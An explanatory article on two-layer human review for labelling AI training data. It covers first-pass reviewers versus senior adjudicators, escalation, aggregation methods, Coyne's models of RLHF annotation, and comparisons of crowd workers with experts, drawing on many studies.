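# Separating quick non-expert judgments from senior adjudication when people label AI training data

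## What two-layer human review is

For many tasks, machine-learning models learn from examples that people have labelled. A person might label a comment as abusive or harmless, or mark the better of two chatbot replies. In two-layer human review, a large group of first-pass reviewers labels the items, usually quickly and often without specialist training. A much smaller group of senior reviewers takes the contested items and has authority to set the final label. Academic projects and commercial data teams both use this arrangement, under various names. The senior reviewers may be called judges, master coders, validators or quality analysts.

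### One answer through the pipeline

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot late one evening that her father has swallowed a double dose of his blood-pressure tablets, and asks whether she should worry. The chatbot replies in a friendly tone, lists some symptoms to watch for and suggests that she ring the pharmacist in the morning. The company behind the chatbot wants to know whether this reply is safe, so it shows the exchange to two first-pass reviewers who cannot see each other's work. It recruits them from its reviewer pool, which might be crowd workers on an online marketplace or licensed nurses. Each has about a minute to judge the reply. One marks it "safe" because it is calm and points to a professional, while the other marks it "unsafe" because it suggests waiting hours before calling one.

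The escalation rule decides which items go from the first pass to senior reviewers. The simplest rule escalates every item on which two people disagree. Rules can also set a threshold. In *OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad problems for testing models that reason over several images, a case was escalated when reviewers contradicted each other on validity or when their ratings differed by at least two points.

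The blood-pressure reply goes to the senior reviewer. She checks the guideline, the written instructions that define each label, and finds that any reply about a possible overdose must first direct the user to "urgent help". The rule does not mention pharmacists, so she has to decide what "urgent" covers before labeling the reply. She decides that help that won't be available for nine hours is not urgent, and labels the reply "unsafe".

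This step is adjudication. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Annotation and Adjudication* defines it as the point at which a project turns its annotators' work into the "gold standard" for machine learning. "Reference label" is a more careful name, since the label may still be wrong, or competent people may still dispute it. The reply now enters the training set marked "unsafe". The project may discard the two original marks at this point, though some projects keep them, as in *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026).

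Adjudication is one form of aggregation, which is any rule for turning several people's judgments of an item into one label or one distribution. The standard practice in AI research is to collect three to five ratings and take a majority vote, with no senior reviewer, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), which assesses how language-technology papers report their human labelling, has categories for several other methods, including discussion until the annotators agree, votes weighted by each annotator's reliability, and soft labels, which keep the spread of opinion as a probability. With a soft label, the chatbot's reply would enter the training set as 50% unsafe.

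If both reviewers had marked the reply "safe", no senior reviewer would have seen it. To check for mistakes in such cases, the project sends senior reviewers an audit sample, which is a random selection of items that includes ones the first reviewers agreed on. Senior reviewers for *OMIBench* re-evaluated a random 5% of the week's examples without knowing who had labelled them.

Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different people label the same items, usually corrected for chance agreement. The correction matters because two reviewers who mark nearly everything "safe" will agree most of the time, whatever they read.

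### Where the labels go

The same judgment can serve different purposes. In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reviewers write or approve the answers that the model should imitate. They would reject the blood-pressure reply. Specialists can also write this material. Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* (2026) describes contractors from fields such as animal husbandry and aviation who develop tasks that reflect their real work.

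Reviewers label preference pairs by comparing two responses. The sociologist Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing*, reproduces a Guardian report in which a worker at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, describes this job. She receives a prompt with two sample responses, chooses the one that fits the guidelines better, and rates it for violations. A developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which learns to score outputs as the reviewers would have ranked them. Those scores then steer the chatbot's training. A reviewer's mistake therefore reaches the chatbot through the reward model, which may have generalised from it.

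Labels also train safety classifiers, separate models that detect harmful text. TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* describes the method as feeding a model labelled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse until it can recognise such content elsewhere.

The last use is evaluation rather than direct training. Many organisations now have a language model, known as an LLM judge, score outputs in place of human reviewers or beside them. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports Google guidance that these judges can favour longer answers, change their verdict when the options are reordered, and miss unsafe outputs. To find such faults, a developer needs a test set with human labels. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, built one for the company Forum AI. Two experts independently classified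 about 150 sources that chatbots had cited in answers about the news, a senior expert settled their differences, and the team scored its LLM judge against the result. Errors in the reference labels are especially harmful here because a judge can be marked wrong for a correct answer.

### Speed, knowledge and authority

The terms "junior" and "senior" each combine three variables: how much time a person spends on an item, how much they know about its subject, and whether their label is final. In practice, senior reviewers often work quickly, lack subject knowledge, or don't have the final say.

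Suppose a cardiologist with two hundred items still to do has forty seconds for the blood-pressure reply, while a retired librarian has half an hour and the guideline open. The cardiologist is still more likely to judge correctly whether the double dose is dangerous. But the librarian may well be better at judging whether "ring the pharmacist in the morning" meets the guideline's demand for urgent help, because that depends on careful reading. Neither reviewer's judgment is final unless the project gives that reviewer the authority to decide.

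In documented pipelines, too, the time allowed for a task can shrink while everything else stays the same. In the report that Casilli reproduces, one rater's timer fell from 30 minutes a task to 15, although she still had to read, fact-check and rate roughly 500 words per response, and sometimes more.

A reviewer's role also may not match her subject knowledge. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, relaying a TechCrunch story of December 2024, describes internal guidance telling GlobalLogic's reviewers not to skip prompts that required specialist knowledge. Earlier guidelines had told them to skip such prompts, but now they were to rate the parts they understood and add a note. Google answered that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. The point about style and format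 has some merit, since a reviewer who cannot check a proof can still see that it is badly laid out. But if she gives only one overall score, the people who use it cannot tell whether she was judging the content or the presentation.

Adjudicators do not always get their authority from expertise either. Beck's dissertation on data annotation describes a pipeline in which a language model extracts carbon-dioxide emission values from PDF documents and non-experts adjudicate. He finds that this can substantially reduce the need for domain experts, plausibly because checking a figure against a page takes more patience than training. In *Universal Dependencies for Learner English* (2016), a grammatical annotation of sentences written by language learners, a third annotator called the "judge" settled disputes between an annotator and a reviewer. The role gave the judge the power to side with either,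 choose a third reading, or correct errors that both had missed.

The clearest case is perhaps *SemClinBr* (2020), a collection of Portuguese clinical texts. A nurse and a medical student labelled each text, and a physician resolved their differences. When the project needed another adjudicator, it promoted the nurse because she had more hospital experience than the student. Her medical knowledge was the same after the promotion, but she could now decide which label counted.

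People who design a review process need to know why a label is unreliable, because each cause needs a different fix. More time per item will help a reviewer who is rushing but do little for one who doesn't know the chemistry involved. If the guideline is vague, neither more time nor more knowledge will settle the question, and someone with authority has to choose an interpretation.

### Origins

The pattern predates chatbots and took shape in linguistics, where researchers needed large bodies of text with consistent grammatical markings. *The Proposition Bank* (Palmer, Gildea and Kingsbury, 2005) describes a project that marked up a million words of the Wall Street Journal to show, for each verb, who did what to whom. A rule-based program drafted the labels, with 83% accuracy on pilot data. Two annotators then corrected every instance blind, and an adjudicator resolved their differences.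 The more than 30 annotators ranged from undergraduates to holders of doctorates. Undergraduates were cheap but tended to stay only a few months, so the project had to keep training new ones. Linguists made the best judgments overall, though several non-linguists were also excellent. A small team of highly trained linguists wrote the definitions and handled the disputes, and one of them, Olga Babko-Malaya, did most of the adjudication.

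A year later, *OntoNotes* (Hovy, Marcus and colleagues, 2006) added a test before the main labelling, so that disagreement could reveal bad definitions as well as bad labels. For each ambiguous word, a linguist grouped the dictionary senses into broader ones, and two annotators used them to label 50 sentences. If the two agreed less than 90% of the time, the linguist revised the groupings before work continued.

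From about 2008, when researchers began to test paid online crowds on language tasks, the first layer shifted from project staff who had trained together to strangers whom a company paid per item. This widened the gap in training between the layers. Recently, some projects have narrowed it again by recruiting specialists for the first pass.

### Spotify's annotation platform

The music company Spotify describes its pipeline of this newer sort in *How We Generated Millions of Content Annotations* (2024). Spotify uses the labels to train and test models that, for example, place a new track on the right artist's page or find podcast episodes that break platform rules. "Core annotators" review every case first, and "quality analysts" take the ambiguous or complex ones. Project managers maintain the training materials and connect the reviewers with the engineers. A system built on a language model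 labels items in parallel with the people.

Cases reach the analysts in two ways. Core annotators can escalate cases they find ambiguous or complex. For some tasks, the platform also computes an agreement score across annotators and automatically escalates any item without a clear resolution. One such task is detecting music that plays under speech in a podcast, where Spotify notes that experts may disagree.

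Both layers consist of domain experts. Spotify describes its quality analysts as "top-level" experts, so they have more expertise than the first layer and a different kind of authority. In an early trial, the company's engineers made a set of labels ten times larger and tripled annotator productivity, but they did so by automating manual steps in the workflow. These figures do not establish how well two-layer review works. Spotify calls the analysts' labels the most trustworthy, but its account gives no accuracy figures for either layer.

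### Why use two layers

The simplest reason to separate the two layers is that senior time is scarce. *Designing a Rigorous Data Annotation Pipeline* (Burleigh, 2026), a guide for education researchers, gives two "master coders" the final say on labels and on the meaning of the rubric. After the other annotators have trained against the master coders' labels, two of them label about 20% of the remaining data, and a master coder adjudicates where they differ. One person labels each of the other items. Even so, Burleigh warns that the method is slow, costly and hard to scale up quickly.

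*SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI tutors, shows how much senior time layering can save. In one stage, three workers labelled each of 3,600 items and the majority ruled. A senior researcher stepped in only when all three gave different answers, which happened on 152 items, or 4.2%. This meant that nobody senior reviewed the items on which two workers outvoted a third who was right.

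The other reason is that some labels need interpretation. Votes from ten more first-pass reviewers on the blood-pressure reply would have shown how people tend to read "urgent", but would not have set its meaning for the next thousand items. A senior reviewer can decide what it means and have the guideline changed. In Goldfarb and colleagues' method, the senior expert settles the single item, and the team rewrites the standard when disagreement over it persists.

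The senior label may not be more reliable than the labels it replaces. Escalated items are selected for difficulty, so they are also the ones the senior reviewer is most likely to get wrong, and other senior reviewers might well disagree with her. The usual statistics don't measure how reliable her label is. Palmer and colleagues report high agreement, but they measured it between the two annotators before adjudication, so it doesn't show how often a second adjudicator would have agreed with the first. Hovy and colleagues compared annotators with the adjudicated result and found 91.8% agreement on which phrases refer to the same thing. This shows that the adjudicator seldom overruled either annotator, but the figure would be the same if all three shared a mistake.

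Goldfarb and colleagues concede that expert consensus, including their own panel's, is not objective truth, and that they do not yet know whether equally qualified experts would have set materially different labels. One senior reviewer can reliably provide consistency, since she applies the same interpretation throughout. A model trained on her labels will learn that interpretation, including any mistakes in it.

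## Deciding what each layer is asked to judge

Before a team chooses its reviewers, it has to decide what to ask them. In the blood-pressure example, both first-pass reviewers had to say whether the reply was safe, but they could have understood the question differently. One may have reported his impression that the reply was calm and nothing seemed wrong, while the other may have applied what she took to be the company's rule. When reviewers are asked "which answer do you prefer?" or "did anything seem wrong?", they report their own reactions, which takes no training, and nobody else knows those reactions better. To answer "Does this breach rule 4, and why?", a reviewer has to know the rule and interpret it, and a colleague can show that she misread it.

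Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tested how much the question affects agreement. They randomly split 60 people into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.20 in the first group, 0.78 in the second and 0.15 in the third.

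So the official-sounding question made no difference by itself. Without detailed guidelines, people seem to have fallen back on their own views, and the posts they disagreed about did not differ systematically between the first and third groups. A team that asks for an interpretation but doesn't supply the rule in detail will probably collect personal reactions and mistake them for interpretations of the rule. The 0.78 shows only that the second group applied the same rule, and it could have been just as high with a bad rule.

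If the model will have to judge whether a reply breaks a rule, reviewers should judge that too. A team that wants to avoid interpretation might instead ask reviewers only for facts, such as how many hours the reply delays help, and work out for itself which delays break the rule. But *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people label the same object differently when asked a factual question than when asked whether the object violates a rule based on those facts. Models trained on the factual labels have a notable measurement error when they judge violations.

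### What the reviewers are for

Whether a senior reviewer may change an answer depends on why the team wanted it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method described earlier, people's choices train a reward model. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that these people may be doing one of three jobs, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. He discusses when system designers may overrule reviewers, but the reasoning also applies to a senior reviewer who acts for the designers.

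Under **extension**, reviewers stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case, so the right answer is whatever the designers would have said. The team should therefore choose reviewers whose judgments match the designers' and test them against the designers' own labels. Because each case has one right answer, disagreement among reviewers is noise, and a majority vote is usually enough to settle it. A senior reviewer who speaks for the designers can freely overrule a wrong label, since the designers have no reason to keep it. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. It counted against applicants for the labelling work if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time.

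**Evidence.** Reviewers may know something that the designers don't. On questions of fact, the team should choose people for their knowledge, and agreement among them is a reasonable check. Coyne defends majority voting on such questions with an argument that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, adding voters makes the majority more reliable. The argument fails when the voters share a misconception. A senior reviewer may overrule a factual label, but she needs a better reason than her rank, such as a source that the others hadn't read. If three pharmacists disagree with her about a dose and she has no such reason, she should treat their disagreement as a sign that she may be wrong.

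Reviewers can also supply evidence about what a community thinks, for instance whether people find a phrase offensive. The pool should then resemble the community, although Coyne allows that a team could use people who are good at detecting the community's views. Low agreement is no longer a fault, since the community may be divided. The team should report the result as a percentage, because a split such as 60–40 is what it set out to measure. A senior reviewer can question whether the sample was representative but has no grounds for changing anyone's answer.

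**Authority.** In Coyne's last model, the reviewers decide as representatives of the public, like a small legislature. Their decision counts because of who they are, even if the designers think it mistaken. A lone worker on a labelling platform doesn't have this standing, but Coyne thinks a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the designers consent to be bound. The team can't validate the result by measuring agreement between reviewers or comparing it with the designers' own labels, so it can only check that the procedure was fair. Majority rule is the usual starting point for combining the reviewers' judgments, though a minority that loses every vote may have a claim to extra weight. Coyne calls mixing authority with extension flatly inconsistent, because a senior reviewer who overrules the group removes the independence that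 gave it authority.

Few companies will want reviewers to bind them in this way. Extension is a reasonable choice, and it keeps responsibility for the results with the company. But if a company advertises the public's judgment while its own staff quietly correct the labels, some of the blame for a harmful answer appears to pass to people who never had control.

Pipelines more often mix the models by accident. Removing reviewers who disagree with the designers makes sense under extension, but it ruins a survey of community standards. Vague instructions cause the same confusion. InstructGPT's labellers were asked to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they could not tell whether to use the company's standard, the public's or their own. He suggests this may partly explain why agreement in such projects is often low. He doesn't test the idea, but Röttger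 and colleagues' third group, which had a formal question and almost no guidance, had low agreement, as he would expect.

### Splitting one answer into several questions

Coyne recommends splitting the judgment into separate dimensions and building a pipeline for each, with its own reviewers, instructions and aggregation method. The question "Is this helpful?" covers correctness, coherence, complexity and length, and no single group of people is right for judging all four. The blood-pressure reply shows how the split would work.

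| Dimension | Question | Who answers | What the senior reviewer may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Did this reply sound calm, alarming or dismissive to you?" | A varied group of ordinary users | Set the tone the company wants, but leave the ratings alone |
| Factual accuracy | "Is what the reply says about a double dose correct?" | Pharmacists or doctors with time to check a source | Overrule if she has better evidence |
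| Policy compliance | "Does the reply first direct the user to urgent help?" | Trained first-pass reviewers with the guideline open | Overrule freely and rewrite the guideline |

Judging tone involves two questions. The first is whether a chatbot ought to sound warm or neutral. No fact settles this, and Coyne argues that the company has something like a property right in how its product speaks, so the company can choose. The second is how readers would take the reply, such as whether a worried daughter would hear it as calm or dismissive. This is a fact about readers that a senior reviewer can't discover by thinking harder about the text, so the team should ask people like the users and keep the spread of their answers.

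For factual accuracy, Coyne uses the example of a medication dose. The correct dose is an objective matter, and the designers have no special insight into it, so people with medical knowledge should judge it. If crowd workers do the first pass, they should not be given this question. When two pharmacists disagree, a senior one can settle it by checking the dose against a reference work.

Policy compliance is extension, because the company wrote the rule. Careful first-pass reviewers can apply it without medical training, and the senior reviewer decides what "urgent" covers. If a double dose of these particular tablets is usually harmless, the reply might be medically sound and still break the rule. The model couldn't learn from a single "unsafe" label whether the problem was accuracy or compliance.

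Separate pipelines cost more, and somebody has to combine their results, since a reward model usually produces one score. Coyne leaves open how much accuracy is worth how much warmth, but he notes that a single overall rating also weighs the dimensions against each other, using weights that nobody chose. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) estimated those weights. One group of crowd workers gave chatbot responses an overall score from 1 to 5, and another group marked specific errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most and factual errors lowered it much less, so a company that wanted factual errors to count more than refusals would not get that from overall ratings.

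Putting several boxes on one form does not solve the problem either. Hosking and colleagues included responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Reviewers rightly marked these down for relevance, but also for factual accuracy and self-contradiction, although neither depends on the prompt and the instructions told them to judge facts in absolute terms. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression affected the other ratings. People who had just checked a response for listed errors also gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely than did the scores of people who had never seen the list. A team that wants both a reaction and an error check should get them from different people, or at least ask for the reaction first.

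### When a correction destroys data

The case against overruling raters is strongest when their reaction is what the team wants to measure. Suppose fifty readers rate the tone of the blood-pressure reply and fifteen find it dismissive. If a senior reviewer thinks the tone is fine and changes those fifteen ratings, the company can no longer see what it asked readers to find out, which is that 30% of them found the reply dismissive. The same applies to ratings of offence, clarity and preference. A majority vote would do similar damage, as Röttger and colleagues warn, because a single label hides the disagreement and may discard a minority's view.

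Annotators sometimes react in ways that a company wouldn't want its model to copy. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black annotators were more likely than others to rate African American English as toxic. A team has good reason not to train on such ratings, but it can make that decision openly, as a matter of policy, and leave the original ratings unchanged to preserve the evidence of bias.

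Careless answers are harder to deal with, because in a survey of reactions a mistake can look like an unusual opinion. The safest checks don't depend on the reviewer's opinion. Hosking and colleagues' mismatched responses also worked as a check of this kind. Reviewers rated them below the other response in the pair more than 97% of the time, so most were evidently paying attention. A project can drop reviewers who fail such a check without judging their views.

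Defenders of senior correction can reply that first-pass reviewers asked about substance often respond to surface features, and that in those cases a correction removes an error. Hosking and colleagues measured this by giving chatbots hidden instructions about tone, which made some responses authoritative and others cautious. Crowd workers, who were told to check on Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each response contained a factual error, and the three researchers checked a subset themselves. With no instruction about tone, the crowd found factual errors in 4.3% of responses and the researchers in 20.3%. In the authoritative responses, the crowd found fewer errors (2.2%) and the researchers found more (24.6%). The gap was smallest for the cautious responses, where the crowd found errors in 7.1% and the researchers in 12.5%.

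The researchers' labels are an imperfect standard, since they knew what they were looking for and describe their own ratings as not strictly unbiased. The models also date from 2023. Still, a gap of 22 percentage points is too large to explain by a few debatable cases. The cause of the gap is less clear. Judging by the study's pay rates, workers spent roughly three minutes on each pair of responses and had to check each response for seven kinds of error. They may have missed errors because they had too little time, and the same people might have caught many of them in a slower first pass.

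Newer work finds a similar pattern in ordinary ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 chatbot responses that 1,396 people had rated in late 2023. Among responses to the same prompt, length had the strongest association with the rating. Responses one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. People also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, but the density of numbers and names in the text made almost no difference to that perception. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French site where people choose between two chatbot answers, found that formatting was associated with winning. Much of that association was shared with length, but bold type and a varied vocabulary remained distinct signals. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which examines when people trust an AI's answer to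 a question, the presence of quotes was the best predictor of what people did but only a weak sign that the answer was correct.

These three results are associations. A longer answer may contain more information, and the French study attributes a substantial part of its pattern to differences between the models that wrote the answers. Only Hosking and colleagues deliberately changed the tone and compared the crowd's error counts with a second check.

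The reply works for questions of fact but not for preferences. If a first-pass reviewer has marked a confident answer as accurate and a pharmacist finds a mistake in it, the pharmacist's label should stand. But someone who prefers the confident version really does prefer it, and a team is wrong to use that preference as evidence of accuracy. The team should record it as a preference and ask someone else the factual question.

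More concrete questions also help. Chen and colleagues found that how much people said they valued qualities such as factuality and creativity did not, on average, predict how much they rewarded the text features chosen to represent those qualities. Specific complaints were more informative, as people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in their later ratings. "Was this too long?" is therefore probably a better question for a first-pass reviewer than "How much do you value concision?"

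### Putting the senior judgment into a rubric

Senior reviewers can also do their work before labelling starts, by writing down what a good answer must contain. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, a test of reward models for Chinese law. People with legal training wrote a rubric for each question, based on a reference answer. A simple formula or a language model then scored many candidate responses against the rubric. The team paired better responses with worse ones whose scores were at least 10% apart, and the better response had to be in the top half. Five master's students in law then checked the pairs, and the team kept the 1,331 pairs where the student preferred the same response as the automatic scorer.

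One question concerns a company that has not paid a fine of 70,000 yuan. Under the rubric, a full answer explains that the agency should send a written demand, that the fine grows by 3% a day up to a cap equal to the original amount, and that the agency must apply to a court for enforcement within three months. Both responses mention the demand, the extra fine and the court, but the preferred one gives the 3% and the cap, while the other mentions only a certain proportion. A reader in a hurry might well have chosen the vaguer response because it is laid out in numbered steps, but the rubric makes the missing figure easy to see.

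The checking was slow, though, taking the students 560 hours, or about 25 minutes for every pair in the final set. In a double-blind check of 5% of pairs, two people agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was 65% on analysis tasks, such as weighing evidence, and 96% on drafting legal documents. The 96% figure probably makes the rubric look more reliable than it is. For the long drafting tasks, the students could also read the language model's reasons for its scores, and two people who have read the same explanation are more likely to agree, whether or not it is right. The figures for single categories also come from few pairs.

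Huang and colleagues asked models to draft a rubric for each question before comparing the responses, which would be cheaper than having lawyers write the rubrics. GPT-4o's accuracy rose slightly, from 74.6% to 75.9%, but Kimi-K2.5's fell from 80.7% to 71.8%. The researchers think the likely explanation is that the models wrote generic criteria, such as clarity and completeness, whereas the lawyers had named the specific legal points at issue.

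Even a good rubric leaves some decisions open. Under Huang and colleagues' instructions, if two responses do about equally well on the rubric and one contains a serious professional error, the student may decide on the error, but must then judge what counts as serious. Students could also note that a rubric item looked wrong, but somebody then has to decide whether they are right. The team dropped every pair on which the student and the scorer disagreed, so the benchmark doesn't show how to settle such cases. Dropping them is a sensible way to build a clean test, but a team that labelled its training data this way would lose many of the items its model most needed to learn from.

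A rubric also cannot establish that its standard is right. Two psychiatrists with different clinical outlooks might write incompatible rubrics for the same reply, and first-pass reviewers could apply either consistently. Rubrics will still have gaps in their wording, like the one over "urgent" in the blood-pressure guideline, because nobody can foresee every case.

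## How crowd workers and experts compare as reviewers

Once a team has decided what to ask, it has to find people to answer. Experts are scarcer and more expensive than crowd workers, so the team needs to know how much better the experts' labels are.

*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) compared crowd workers' labels with existing expert labels on five language tasks. The researchers collected ten answers per item from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. All 21,690 answers cost about $26.

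In the most detailed comparison, workers read 100 news headlines and scored each from 0 to 100 for six emotions. The researchers then measured the correlation between these scores and those of a group of experts, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. On average, a single expert's scores correlated with the other experts' at 0.58, and a single worker's correlated with the experts' at 0.42. Averaging the scores of four workers raised the correlation to 0.59, so on this task it took about four non-experts to match one expert. The number varied by emotion, from two workers for anger, disgust and sadness to seven for joy and nine for surprise. For fear, ten workers still fell slightly short.

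The other tasks gave similar results. When workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, the majority vote of ten matched the experts' label 89.7% of the time. The experts had agreed with each other on 91% and 96% of items in different parts of that collection. When workers judged which of two events in a text happened first, their majority matched the experts on 94% of items. Workers also rated how similar pairs of words were, and their average ratings were about as close to the established scores as the ratings in an earlier study. In the last task, workers chose the meaning of "president" in each of 177 passages, and their majority disagreed with the expert label only once. Nine of the ten workers had voted against that label, which turned out to be wrong because it described the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

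Snow and colleagues chose these tasks because they seemed natural and learnable for non-experts. Every answer was a number or a choice from a short list, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. The expert version of the event task, for instance, had fourteen possible relations between events, while the workers chose only between "before" and "after". A fluent reader of English already knows most of what these tasks require. The results are good evidence that crowds can label such material, but they don't show that four crowd workers could replace someone with specialist training, such as a pharmacist.

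### Individuals and groups

The finding that four workers match one expert compares a group with an individual. Averaging would have helped the experts too, so the finding doesn't show that a crowd is as good as a panel of experts. Many later comparisons also mix groups and individuals, and their results can depend as much on the number of people as on what they know.

Suppose each worker is right on 80% of items and their mistakes are unrelated. By Condorcet's reasoning, a majority of three is then right on about 90% of items, because the majority is wrong only when at least two of them mislabel the same item. But if an item contains a trap that catches 60% of people, a majority of three gets it right only 35% of the time, compared with 40% for one person.

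Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, gives a recent example of the gain from voting. People read Reddit comments containing the word "they" and decided whether it referred to a group, to nobody in particular or to one specific person. Hartmann scored their answers against his own labels, which closely matched those of a colleague in linguistics. Crowd workers who had declared expertise in "English language" on their profiles were right 68.5% of the time, and workers who had not were right 69.0% of the time. Seven linguistics students, recruited for their good results in class, reached 80.8%, but with so few students the difference from the crowd was not statistically significant.

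Hartmann then combined the votes of the students and the self-declared experts, 48 people in all. Individually they averaged about 70% accuracy, but their majority vote was right on 86.2% of items. Choosing workers who had ticked a box marked "English language" did not improve accuracy, and Hartmann suspects that many workers did not take the phrase to mean linguistics. A company that recruits "experts" by self-description may run into the same problem. The best individual, a student, scored 95.7% on the 48 comments they labelled, well above the majority and slightly above the best language model. A team can look for people like this by using a test with known answers.

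Known answers can also improve the vote. Snow and colleagues used some expert labels to estimate each worker's reliability and weighted the votes by it, which raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points on the sentence task. In the simplest version of their formula, a worker with accuracy *a* gets a weight of log(*a*/(1 − *a*)), so one worker who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time.

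Another advantage of groups is that no one person's habits dominate. Snow and colleagues trained simple programs to score headlines, and programs trained on one crowd label per headline beat programs trained on one expert's labels for five of the seven ratings. The researchers suggest this was because several workers contributed to each set of crowd labels, whereas each expert set carried one person's bias.

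The number of experts in the comparison also matters. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), for example, one expert agreed with a crowd majority on 88.3% of a sample of TikTok items checked for hate speech. A second expert might have agreed more or less often, and without one it is hard to know how much of the remaining 11.7% is crowd error.

### What would settle a disagreement

One way to predict whether expertise will help is to ask what would settle a disagreement between two careful reviewers.

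Some disagreements between labelers are about **perception**, and looking again is enough to settle them. If two people disagree about whether two photographs are copies of the same picture, one of them has probably missed something. Such mistakes come mostly from haste or inattention, and different people make them on different items, so a majority vote removes most of them and an expert has little to add.

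**Knowledge** is different because reviewers can't gain it by looking again. If two people disagree about whether a double dose of blood-pressure tablets is dangerous, rereading the chatbot's reply won't settle it. Extra votes may not help either, because people who lack the knowledge tend to make the same mistakes. In Hosking and colleagues' study, for example, crowd workers missed errors in confident answers. An expert should do much better if she has time to use what she knows.

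In cases of **contested interpretation**, both reviewers may have read the text carefully and know the same facts, but they apply the label differently. For example, they might disagree about whether "ring the pharmacist in the morning" is dismissive. Experts who have learned the same definition will tend to agree on such items, though their agreement doesn't prove other readers wrong. Experts may disagree as much as anyone if they have learned different definitions or if the project's definition has a gap.

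Snow and colleagues' tasks mostly involve perception, and the crowds did well, as this scheme predicts. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for finding faulty items in image collections, provides a cleaner test because the same people did several tasks. Crowd workers with a medical background checked images for three problems, and three dermatologists rechecked some of the images under the same instructions. The crowd agreed with the dermatologists' majority on 96% of images when judging whether a picture was off-topic or nearly a duplicate, but on only 67% when judging whether an image's label was wrong. Workers without medical training might well have done worse.

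However, knowledge does not guarantee a good label. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long, AI-written research reports. The specialists had all published in the relevant field, had proposed the research questions themselves, and knew their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. They were still right on only 60.8% of the hidden claims with known answers, most of which contained an error the researchers had planted. Checking one claim properly can take hours, and a report may contain hundreds of claims.

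The specialists did much better when they could see evidence. In later rounds, an AI system that disagreed with the current label had to submit its reasons, and the specialist decided whether they were stronger than the existing ones. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. The improvement had at least two causes: the specialists had an easier question, and the AI systems became more capable from round to round. Still, the early result suggests that experts may not reach the accuracy expected of them under a crowd worker's time limit.

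### Restaurant reviews

Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, compared four sources of labels for German restaurant reviews. In the simpler task, labellers chose what a sentence was about, such as food or service, and whether the opinion was positive, negative or neutral. In the harder one, they also marked the exact words that named the thing under review. Three crowd workers and three students independently labelled each of 1,000 sentences, and a language model labelled each sentence five times. A majority vote decided the final label within each of these three sources. One PhD student provided the expert labels.

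The researchers measured how well the members of each group agreed, then trained several models on each set of labels and tested them on separate sentences labelled by two experienced annotators. The table gives the results for one of these models, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1. All figures are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when labels are missing or wrongly added.

| Source of labels | Agreement, simple task | Agreement, exact words | Trained model, simple task | Trained model, exact words |
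|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 79.0 | 32.4 | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 63.4 | 50.5 | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Language model | 97.2 | 90.2 | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| One expert | – | – | 86.4 | 71.5 |

On the simple task, who supplied the labels made almost no difference. Across all the models the researchers trained or prompted, the expert's labels beat the crowd's by at most 1.3 points. This fits the labeling scheme, because anyone who reads German can see that a complaint about a slow waiter concerns service. The result also shows that a majority vote can correct individual mistakes. Two students misread the guideline and marked topics as "neutral" when the sentence never mentioned them. Agreement fell to about 51 in two of the five batches, probably because each included one of these students, but the other two annotators in each batch could outvote them.

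When reviewers had to mark exact words, the expert's labels scored 5 to 13 points higher than the crowd's, depending on the model. The difficulty lay in learning the conventions for where a phrase should begin and end, since finding the words for a dish takes no special knowledge of restaurants. Crowd workers often marked phrases that were too long or split one phrase into several, and the two experienced annotators had needed several rounds of discussion to settle such points.

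Voting works poorly for labels that combine a topic, an opinion and an exact phrase, because reviewers have to agree on all three. If three people mark three slightly different phrases, no phrase has a majority and the label may be lost. This probably helps explain why the crowd and student sets contained noticeably fewer labels than the others.

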